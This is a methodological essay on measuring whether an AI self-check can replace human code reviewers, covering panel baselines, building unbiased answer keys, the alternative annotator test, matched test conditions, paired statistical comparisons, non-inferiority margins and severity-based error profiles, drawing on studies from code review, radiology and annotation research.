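A panel pools several people's verdicts by vote or discussion. European breast screening already works this way, so a panel is the right baseline for replacing that process. Elsewhere, a panel shows how much a team could gain by asking more people.

The gain depends on how the panel combines its verdicts. Three typical reviewers miss only 63 defects if one flag is enough to stop a change. If the majority decides, they miss 250, the same as one reviewer alone, because each of them finds only half the defects. Majority voting does reduce false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of sound changes, a majority would wrongly flag about 3%, compared with 27% under the one-flag rule. Experts gain more from voting, because each finds 80% of the defects. Three of them miss 52 by majority vote, while one alone misses 100.

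*TasteBench* (2026) shows that an AI can match one person and still fall well short of a group. It tests how well models predict tasting panels' rankings of food products. The researchers checked whether each of 627 untrained tasters ranked pairs of products in the same order as the rest of the panel did on average. The median taster agreed with the panel on 65.0% of pairs, and the best model on 66.1%. On a wider set of pairs, the model scored 68.3%, about as good as a panel of two. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable score is about 82.5%, based on how well the rankings from two halves of the panel matched. A company that relies on one untrained taster would lose no accuracy by using the model, but one that relies on a large panel would lose a lot.

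An individual expert can also disagree with a panel's pooled verdict. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were strong. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it would fail even if the baseline were an individual expert.

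The results for AI are more favourable on health questions. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models handle health conversations. A second model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, grades their answers against a list of criteria. To test such graders, OpenAI published 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports how another model, Gemma-4-31B, performed on the same cases, measured by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' verdicts. The physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another.

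Gemma therefore agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed among themselves, so it passes if the baseline is an individual physician. It may not pass if the baseline is a panel. Suppose each physician reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them will then agree 68% of the time. A grader that is right 83% of the time will agree with a physician 70% of the time, which puts it slightly ahead, as Gemma was. But a majority vote of three such physicians would be right 90% of the time, compared with the grader's 83%. These figures are invented and use simple agreement rather than F1 scores, but they show that a grader can narrowly beat individual physicians and still do clearly worse than a small panel.

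Matching individual physicians also doesn't make one grader interchangeable with another. *MeditronFO* compared Gemma's scores for one OpenAI model with the scores OpenAI had published for it. Gemma's scores were 11.6 points higher on the hard questions and 6.4 points lower on the criteria that physicians had agreed on. A team that changed graders halfway through a project could mistake a gap like this for a change in the quality of the work.

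In some settings, a panel's verdict is the one that counts, so agreement with individuals doesn't matter. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. The examination has a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge and a written part, in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case and draft a judgment. The models did well enough on the test, but none passed the written part.

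Karp and colleagues also had AI models grade the answers, and the grades often differed from the official examining committee's. They argue that average accuracy is not enough in law, where each decision has to be right. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik, all much weaker than today's best, so the results are weak evidence of whether a current model would pass or grade well.

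The choice of baseline would still matter with better models. An AI grader might agree with the committee as often as a typical lawyer would and still pass candidates whom the committee would fail. But a second committee might also have disagreed with the first, and unless we know how often that happens, it is hard to tell how much of the AI's disagreement with the committee is due to the AI's errors.

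## Building an answer key that favours neither people nor AI

Once a team has chosen its reviewers, someone has to decide which changes the answer key will record as defective. If the reviewers or the AI make that decision, it can determine the result of the comparison in advance.

In the running example, we assume that 500 of the 10,000 changes are defective, but a real team knows only about the defects that somebody has found. The table shows how the miss rates change when the key contains only the real defects that the typical reviewer found, only those that the self-check found, or those that either found. We again assume that the reviewer and the self-check miss defects independently.

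| Source of the key | Defects in the key | Typical reviewer's miss rate | Self-check's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true defects | 500 | 50% | 40% |
| Typical reviewer's findings | 250 | 0% | 40% |
| Self-check's findings | 300 | 50% | 0% |
| Findings of either | 400 | 38% | 25% |

When the answer key comes from the reviewer's findings, the reviewer gets a perfect score and the self-check looks much worse, even though it finds more defects. The 150 real defects that only the self-check found are counted as false alarms. A key that combines both sets of findings ranks the two correctly but overstates both scores, because it leaves out the 100 defects that both missed.

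### Keys made from human comments

Most benchmarks for AI code review take their answer key from comments that people left on past changes. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, also started from such comments to build c-CRAB, but turned them into executable tests. They began with 1,313 human comments on 671 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 removed questions, praise and other comments that no test could check, leaving 595. For each of these, it tried to write a test that failed on the original code and passed once the developers had dealt with the comment, and it succeeded for 481. Finally, the coding agent Claude Code tried to fix the code using only the human comment. The researchers discarded any comment whose fix failed the test, leaving 234 comments on 184 pull requests.

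To score a review tool, Zhang and colleagues gave its comments to the same coding agent, let the agent revise the code, and ran the tests. The revised code passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, depending on which of the four tools was used, and 41.5% of the tests passed with at least one tool. Human reviewers scored 100%, which the researchers describe as a clear gap.

The way the tests were built guaranteed the human reviewers a score of 100%. Every test came from a human comment, and the last filter removed any comment that did not lead to a passing fix. The reviewers may still have missed many other faults in those 184 pull requests. Claude Code would also have scored 100% if the researchers had built the tests from its comments in the same way.

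The tools also raised many points that were not in the key. Claude Code alone made 1,336 comments, compared with 234 from the human reviewers. c-CRAB leaves these extra comments unscored, but a benchmark that used the same key to count false alarms would include them all. Zhang and colleagues examined 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 77 of them useful. The sample is small, and "useful" included suggested improvements as well as real defects, but the result suggests that many of the extra comments were not false alarms. The researchers conclude that tools and people could complement each other.

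The tests can also reject a tool's comment that identified the right problem. About 82% of them inspect the text of the code without running it. In one case, a human reviewer warned that a database field limited to 200 characters would run out of space, and recommended a field type without that limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested matching a similar field that allowed 400. It got no credit because the test checked for the reviewer's field type. The human's fix was better, and a test of advice should reward that, but a miss rate should measure whether the checker noticed the problem.

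### Keys made with AI

A key made by a model favours models that make similar mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though not always with the same wrong answer. They all gave the same answer on 319 questions, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. A key based on the models' unanimous answers would record those errors as correct and mark down anyone who disagreed.

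The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work. If the same model also makes the answer key, a misreading it repeats in the work, the check and the key will not count as a miss.

AI can also influence an answer key that is supposed to come from people. c-CRAB excludes 247 of the 481 human comments that had working tests, because Claude Code could not produce a passing fix from them. Some of those comments may have been vague, but others may have described the hardest problems, which would make the final key easier for an AI than the full set of human comments.

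### Later outcomes and executable tests

One way to avoid both biases is to wait and see which changes cause trouble, since neither the reviewers nor the AI choose those cases. A software team can count bug reports, reversed changes and security incidents, much as the MASAI trial counted interval cancers.

The main weakness of outcomes is that they are incomplete. A defect in rarely used code may never be discovered. If a checker flags a change and the developer rewrites it, nobody learns whether the original would have failed, so the team learns little from outcomes about false alarms. Outcomes also take time to collect, and the team may have replaced the model before enough are available.

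Executable tests give an answer within seconds and treat every checker alike, but a flawed test can give the wrong answer. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes fixes for real issues from open-source Python projects, and each fix counts as correct if it passes tests based on the human developers' own fix. OpenAI created the set because tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

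OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty tests survived this screening. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not specified in the description.

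The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which a model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others are sound. Even 16% would distort a comparison of checkers. When a test wrongly rejects a correct change, a checker that passes the change is marked as missing a defect, while one that flags it for no good reason gets credit.

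Published keys can also give AI an unfair advantage. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some benchmark problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's release notes. A human reviewer new to the benchmark would not have this knowledge. A team can reduce this risk by using recent private code.

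### What auditing the labels changed

A replication from November 2026 shows how much a faulty key can affect a checker's score. Jin and Chen (2026) had found that AI reviewers rejected more correct programs when asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and audited the programs, which the original benchmarks had labelled correct or buggy.

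The released tests for one of these benchmarks, MBPP, defined the checks but never ran them, so all 533 entries labelled correct passed, and so did 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag ran the checks, 507 of the entries labelled correct passed and none of the buggy ones did. The 533 entries also covered only 91 tasks, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. Some of the tasks were inconsistent. One asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, but gave 4 as the answer for 5, although 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

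Farrag removed programs whose labels conflicted with stronger tests, then investigated programs that the AI reviewers had rejected despite a "correct" label. In all, 79 programs that survived the first audit turned out to be defective. A systematic check of rejected programs found 39 of these, and a reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of those 39.

| Labels used | False-alarm rate, verdict only | False-alarm rate, explanation and fix |
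|---|---|---|
| As released | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| After the first audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After checking disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first row covers only Python programs and uses the original study's scoring, so better labels account for only part of the drop to the second row. The drop from the second row to the third is more informative because the scoring stayed the same. Most of the apparent false alarms disappeared, and the increase from asking for an explanation and a fix fell from 5.4 percentage points to 2.2. Before the main run, Farrag had chosen five points as the smallest increase that would matter in practice. The results ruled out an increase that large only when scored with the final labels, not with the audited ones.

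Farrag treats the last row as a sensitivity check because the search concentrated on rejected programs. Programs that every reviewer wrongly accepted could still be labelled correct, which would hide the reviewers' misses and slightly understate their false-alarm rate. The result also depends on what counts as a defect. In 29 programs, the only fault occurred at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for the program to store. If those programs count as correct, the two false-alarm rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

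Better labels also don't explain most of the difference from the original study. Under the original scoring, Jin and Chen's models rejected 60.7% of the supposedly correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix, while Farrag's rejected 20.3%. The newer models and changes to the set-up probably explain much of this gap, though the study cannot separate their effects.

### Seeded defects and blind adjudication

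A team that plants errors doesn't have to search for them, because it knows what they are and where. However, the team still needs to confirm that each one is a real error. Farrag found four programs labelled buggy that met their requirements, and another 28 whose only fault was indentation, which the instructions told reviewers to ignore. Planted errors may also differ from those the AI makes in real work. If a model plants them, they may be ones it can easily recognise.

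The changes assumed to be sound need checking too. Suppose the team in the running example seeds defects in some changes and treats 1,000 ordinary AI-written changes as sound. About 50 of those would contain real defects, of which the self-check would flag 30 and the expert 40. Scoring these correct flags as false alarms would add 3 percentage points to the self-check's false-alarm rate and 4 to the expert's, penalising the expert more for finding more defects.

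Another option is blind adjudication, in which independent experts judge every finding without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI. The team first merges duplicates and rewrites the findings in a common style, since the wording could reveal the source. At least two adjudicators then decide whether each finding is valid, running the code where possible, and a third settles disagreements. Nobody whose own reviews are in the test should be an adjudicator.

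Adjudication treats valid new findings fairly, whoever made them, but it is expensive, and the adjudicators can be wrong. They may accept a false claim with a detailed explanation more readily than a true one stated briefly. Adjudication also cannot reveal a defect that nobody flagged. In the running example, there are 100 defects that both the reviewer and the self-check miss, in about 1% of the changes that neither flags. A random sample of 500 of those changes would contain only about five defects. Having experts examine the sample might reveal a large problem, but would give only a rough estimate of the number missed.

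For a self-check, the best main answer key is usually a set of adjudicated findings on the AI's own recent work, because it contains the errors the team needs to catch. Seeded defects are a useful supplement for serious errors too rare to appear often in a sample.

### When there is no single right answer

These methods work when a change is either defective or sound. Competent people may disagree on other judgements, such as whether a function's name is misleading or a report is persuasive. In such cases, annotation researchers often ask several people and record the majority's answer, which can hide a lot of disagreement.

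Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) measured this in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. Kohli's 1,000 questions come from the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI. Most items give a context and a statement, and the annotator decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For the rest, the annotator chooses which of two events better explains a short story. Annotators had to pass a test before starting. The researchers also mixed in items with clear answers and blocked anyone who got too many of them wrong.

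The new majority differed from the old label for 10.6% of the story items and, in the other two source datasets, for 25.0% of the SNLI items and 31.8% of the MNLI items. The SNLI and MNLI figures are high partly because the researchers had chosen items on which only three of the original five annotators agreed. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set.

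In one item, the context describes a woman wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators considered this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". In another, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The original annotators again split three to two in favour of "definitely correct", while the new ones split 50–50. The additional labels corrected the answer to the first item but showed that the second had no majority answer. A key with one label per item would treat the parachute item as if everyone had agreed, and mark half of the annotators wrong.

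Nie and colleagues recommend comparing models with the full distribution of human answers. A simpler option for a team choosing a human baseline is to report results separately for items on which people mostly agree and items on which they don't. An AI that disagrees with the majority on the second group has not necessarily made a mistake.

### The alternative annotator test

When human judgement defines the answer, a team can test whether the AI agrees with a group of people as well as a member of that group does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical procedure for this, which needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

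1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the AI, and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Count how often the AI's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the AI's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the AI's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, called ε, for the AI's lower cost.
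4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators the AI beats after the correction. The AI passes if this is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose three reviewers and an AI judge whether the function names in 100 changes are clear, and the team leaves out reviewer A to compare A with the AI. The AI and A give the same verdict on 70 changes, which count as ties. On the other 30, the two remaining reviewers both agree with A on 14, both agree with the AI on 6, and split on 10, which also count as ties. The 80 ties count for both, so the AI is at least as good as A on 86% of changes, and A is at least as good as the AI on 94%.

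The AI does worse than reviewer A here, but it can still beat A if the allowance, ε, is large enough. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They reason that an AI saves more when it replaces more expensive people. In the example, an ε of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the AI beats A at the usual 0.05 threshold. It does not beat A with an ε of 0.15, which gives a p-value of about 0.06, or 0.1, which gives about 0.33.

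The correction for multiple tests matters too, because each extra comparison gives the AI another chance to win by luck. Suppose the p-values for the three reviewers are 0.004, 0.04 and 0.33. Without the correction, the AI would beat two of the three and pass. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins and allows for overlap between the comparisons. With three reviewers, it requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.009 and the second smallest below about 0.018. The AI then beats only one reviewer, so its winning rate is 0.33 and it fails.

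The choice of ε can decide the result. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3, so a team should set ε before seeing any results. A positive ε may be reasonable when deciding whether a cheaper method is worth using, but it doesn't support a claim that the AI is as good as a person. Calderon and colleagues set ε to zero when the question is whether an AI outperforms people. Their suggested values give the AI the most leeway against experts, whom teams may use because mistakes would be serious. To allow for this, they let users choose a smaller ε or require a higher winning rate.

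Passing the test shows that the AI agrees with the annotators, not that it is correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with distinct categories, an AI that always copies the majority vote gets the best possible score. If three reviewers all pass a defective change and the AI flags it, the AI scores lower than each of them on that change. In the running example, three typical reviewers would all miss about 63 of the 500 defects, and finding any of those would lower an AI's score.

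The test can also be easy to pass when one category is much more common than the other. In the running example, an AI that approved every change would tie with the reviewers on most of them. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items in the rarer category. They also warn that an AI may pass because the annotators are weak, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed.

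The original test needs the same annotators to label all the items, which rarely happens in code review. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and tests whether agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairings, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.

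One of the datasets contained images with known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the AIs that passed were also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement was a good guide to accuracy there, but the average annotator was right 94% of the time. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, because an AI that answers at random can start to pass when agreement falls below 0.1. Even when agreement is high, people and the AI may share a bias, which Omar and colleagues describe as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations.

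## Testing people and AI on the same cases

With reviewers chosen and an answer key in place, the team can give people and the AI the same changes to review, but the test conditions can determine which scores higher. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, tested 100 people online and 20 AI models on the same 960 questions about images. People got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the models beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

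Published human scores seldom come with such details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on image-question benchmarks. Fifty-two gave no human score, 28 gave one without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then applied it to 115 existing ones. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common.

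The most useful details to record for a self-check are among those that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) requests in reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to state who the human participants were, how the developer recruited and tested them, and how their test differed from the AI's. It also asks for the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. With these details, readers who learn that a self-check beat human reviewers can find out whether the reviewers had one minute or ten minutes to check each change.

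### Matching information, tools and time

People and the AI should get the same changes, the same instructions about what counts as a defect, and comparable information and tools. If the self-check can search the whole repository and run the tests, the reviewers should be able to as well. V*, one of the benchmarks in Kang and colleagues' study, tests fine detail in large images. People scored at most 60.6% on it, although its creators had reported 98.95% on the full benchmark. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines is similarly limited by what is shown to them.

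Familiarity with the code is harder to equalise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares outside contractors with a code repository's maintainers on a few real issues. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve the issues. Both groups also graded proposed fixes as if reviewing them for merging. The maintainers' grades had correlations of 88–91% and the contractors' only 50–60%, although the contractors spent more than twice as long grading each fix. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that hired reviewers who have never seen the code are a poor substitute for the team's own.

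Testing people and AI under identical conditions can also be unrealistic. At work, a reviewer can ask a colleague what a change is for, while an AI checking its own work may have the original request in its input. A team deciding whether to replace human review with AI self-checking should let the reviewer and the AI each use what they would have in practice, and record the differences.

Time limits should come from the team's review logs. Paying reviewers by the hour would avoid a problem in the software study, where contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. The bonuses encouraged them to guess, or to give up early and move on to better-paid tasks. Their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of only about 1.5 hours, even though they could spend up to eight paid hours on each task. According to the paper, the 1.5-hour figure is artificially low.

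### Recording human verdicts first

Reviewers should record their verdicts before they see any AI output. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted issues, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. Those who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its points on average and looked mainly at the lines it mentioned. They found more minor issues than developers working alone, but not a greater number of severe ones.

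Radiologists can be swayed even more by suggestions they believe come from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside such suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. If reviewers see the self-check's verdicts first, they will miss some of the same errors, and the reviewers and the self-check will look more alike than they are.

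To also measure how people perform with AI help, a team can ask them for a second verdict after they see the AI's feedback. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, used this order. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong.

### Repeated runs and comparable false alarms

The team should fix the model version, instructions and tools, then run the self-check several times, because the check may flag a defect in one run and miss it in the next. The average miss rate across the runs estimates the miss rate of a single run. The team should count a defect as caught when any of five runs flags it only if the check will be run five times on every change, and it must then count the false alarms from all five runs too. Five runs on 200 defects give a less precise estimate than one run on 1,000, because a defect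 that is hard to spot in one run will probably be hard to spot in the others.

A checker can lower its miss rate just by flagging more changes, so the team should compare miss rates at similar false-alarm rates. If the self-check scores each change, the team can set the threshold so that the self-check's false-alarm rate matches the reviewers', as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms. The team should set the threshold on a separate group of changes, because tuning it on the test itself will make the self-check look better than it is.

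### Why people may do better or worse in a test

Tests often contain far more errors than ordinary work does, which can make people more alert. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists, spread over nine months so that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workflow showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session.

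| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Test session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed at work. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, but its direction fits the usual explanation. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), people who rarely encounter a target demand more evidence before reporting one. They therefore miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, while their ability to tell targets from other items changes little.

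The effect may be weaker in code review. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which it appeared only when people learned whether their answers were right, and code reviewers often don't. The experiments also involved searching images, not reading code. A team should still allow for the effect. Suppose reviewers miss 50% of defects at work but only 35% in a test where half the changes are defective. A self-check that misses 40% would look worse than the reviewers, although it would miss fewer defects at work. If the self-check reviews each change in a new session, it gets no information about how common defects are, so its miss rate should not shift in the same way.

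Other research found the opposite. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic than when they reread the same mammograms in a laboratory. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, offer a possible reason for such results. In two earlier studies that favoured the clinic, readers in the clinic had extra help, such as ultrasound images or computer-aided detection, that they didn't have in the test.

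Soh and colleagues had ten expert readers reread mammograms that they had reported at work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the original decisions was 0.72–0.73 when earlier mammograms were available and 0.69 when they were not, close to the 0.77 for readers who took the same test twice. The readers did somewhat better in the test than at work, perhaps because they found more cancers. A test can therefore overstate how well people perform at work if it includes more errors to find than they usually see, or understate it if it withholds information they usually have.

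The most realistic option is to insert known defects into the normal review queue, as Evans and colleagues did. Reviewers should agree to this in advance, without knowing which changes contain the planted defects, and the team must make sure that none of these defects reaches users. A separate test with realistic proportions takes a lot of reviewing time. If 5% of changes are defective, as in the running example, a test with 200 defects needs 4,000 changes, or about 670 hours of review at ten minutes each. A team that uses a higher proportion of defects to save time should not tell reviewers what it is, and should expect the measured human miss rate to be too low.

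### Comparing the results in pairs

Suppose the self-check and a typical reviewer each review the same 200 defective changes. The self-check misses 80 and the reviewer misses 100.

| | Reviewer caught it | Reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check caught it | 76 | 44 | 120 |
| Self-check missed it | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The 76 defects that both caught and the 56 that both missed do not help to show which is better. Only the 68 on which they disagreed do. If the two were equally good, those 68 should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split of 44 to 24 is from an even one:

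χ² = (44 − 24)² / (44 + 24) = 400 / 68 ≈ 5.9

This gives a p-value of about 0.015, so chance alone would rarely produce a split this uneven. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They recommend the one used here if an error rate slightly above 5% is acceptable, or a variant called mid-p, which also gives a p-value of about 0.015. They advise against the traditional exact version because it too often misses real differences.

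The team should also report the size of the difference. The self-check's miss rate is 10 percentage points lower, with a standard error of √(68 − 20²/200) / 200, or about 4.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 points.

If the team treated the 40% and 50% as results from two separate sets of 200 defects, χ² would be only about 4.0 and the interval would run from 0.3 to 19.7 points. The team would need about 300 defects in each set to match the precision of the paired comparison. Pairing helps here because some defects are hard for both the self-check and the reviewer, and comparing them on the same defects removes that source of variation. If they missed defects independently, they would disagree on about 100 of the 200, split 60 to 40, and χ² would again be 4.0. This comparison doesn't establish how many shared misses are too many.

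The same calculation works for false alarms, using the sound changes. But it treats every change as independent, which can be misleading when there are few reviewers. If four people each read 50 of the defective changes, one weak reviewer could account for much of the difference, and the interval would be too narrow for comparing the self-check with the rest of the team. Using more reviewers helps, as does calculating the interval by repeatedly resampling both reviewers and changes.

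### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

A self-check may be worth using even if it misses slightly more errors than a reviewer, because it is faster and cheaper. The non-inferiority margin is the largest increase in the miss rate that the team would accept. The self-check passes if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. In the example above, every value in the interval means fewer misses by the self-check than by the reviewer, so it passes with any margin.

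A self-check can fail even when its difference from the reviewer is not statistically significant. Suppose instead that the self-check missed 104 defects and the reviewer 100, with 36 missed only by the self-check and 32 only by the reviewer. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.63, so the difference is not significant. But the confidence interval runs from 6 points fewer misses for the self-check to 10 points more. With a margin of 5 points, the self-check fails because the test was too small to rule out an increase of that size.

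A team can choose the margin by converting it into escaped defects. In the running example, which has 500 defects per 10,000 changes, a 5-point margin would let 25 more through, and the team can weigh that against the review hours saved. The margin must also be small compared with the share of defects the reviewer catches. A typical reviewer catches half, so a 10-point margin could mean losing a fifth of those catches. A relative margin like the 20% in the MASAI trial, applied to the miss rate, would allow 10 points against the typical reviewer, who misses 50%, but only 4 against the expert, who misses 20%.

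The team should fix the margin, like the baseline, before seeing any results. It should also compare each new version of the self-check with the human baseline. If each version only has to come within 5 points of the last one, three updates could raise the miss rate by 15 points.

A smaller margin requires a larger sample. If the self-check and the reviewer are equally good and disagree on 34% of defects, as in the table, the team needs about 270 defects for an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin, and about 1,070 with a 5-point margin. If 5% of ordinary changes are defective, collecting 1,070 defects would take more than 21,000 changes.

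### Rare severe errors

Severe defects need a limit of their own. They are also rare, so they usually determine how large the test has to be.

If the self-check catches all 60 severe defects in a test, its true miss rate could still be above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule that applies here. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 60 defects, the limit on the miss rate is therefore about 5%, or one severe defect in 20. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, uses a stricter two-sided limit, which gives 6.0%.

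To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the team would need to see no misses in about 300 severe defects under the simple rule, or 350 under Bland's. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the team would need 229 defects for a 90% chance of seeing at least one miss. Drug-safety researchers plan studies this way. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients given a painkiller. Finding no liver problems among them would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000.

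Comparing the self-check with a reviewer on severe defects is even harder. If both catch all 60 severe defects in a sample, McNemar's test cannot give a result because they never disagree, yet their true miss rates could differ by several percentage points. Most teams will have to seed severe defects or reuse ones from past incidents to get a large enough sample. A team that can find only 60 should report "0 of 60 missed, upper limit about 5%" rather than a miss rate of zero.

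## Comparing the kinds of error each lets through

The totals in the running example give every defect equal weight. Suppose some defects are severe, meaning they would expose private data, lose customers' money or take the service down, and the rest are ordinary.

| Checker | Ordinary defects missed | Severe defects missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-check | 165 | 35 | 200 |
| Typical reviewer | 235 | 15 | 250 |
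| Expert reviewer | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The self-check lets through 70 fewer ordinary defects than the typical reviewer, but 20 more severe ones. If the team switched to the self-check because it misses fewer defects overall, more than twice as many severe defects would reach users. This kind of breakdown of a checker's misses, by kind and severity, is called an error profile.

### Building an error profile

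To build a profile, the team labels every defect in the answer key by kind, severity, ease of later detection and reversibility. The kind is what is wrong with the code, such as faulty logic or a security hole. Severity is how much harm the defect would do. Ease of later detection depends on whether a test, a crash or a complaint would soon reveal the defect. Reversibility depends on whether the team could then undo the damage.

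| Defect | Kind | Severity | Later detection | Can the team undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt log message | Text | Ordinary | Easy | Yes |
| Home page crashes | Logic | Severe | Immediate | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| Some customers pay twice | Logic | Severe | Slow, through complaints | Mostly, with refunds |
| One user can read another's files | Security | Severe | Hard, because nothing fails | No |

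The crash and the security hole are both severe, but users would report the crash within minutes. The security hole might stay open for years, and the team could not make the files private again. Missing the security hole is much worse, but a severity label alone would not show that.

As in blind adjudication, at least two people should label each defect without knowing which checkers missed it. They will sometimes disagree about severity, so a few broad classes work better than many narrow ones. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate bugs as critical, high, medium or low, and checked a sample of 40 ratings. Agreement beyond chance was 0.64 out of a possible 1, and rose to 0.90 when they merged the four levels into two. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, agreement between two developers who rated issues from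 1 to 3 was only 0.315.

The team then reports how many defects each class contains and how many of them each checker missed. It should make a separate table for each label, plus one for defects that are severe, hard to detect later and impossible to undo. Combining all four labels would be less reliable. If each label had three levels, there would be 81 combinations, with only about six of the 500 defects in each on average.

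### Weighting severe defects

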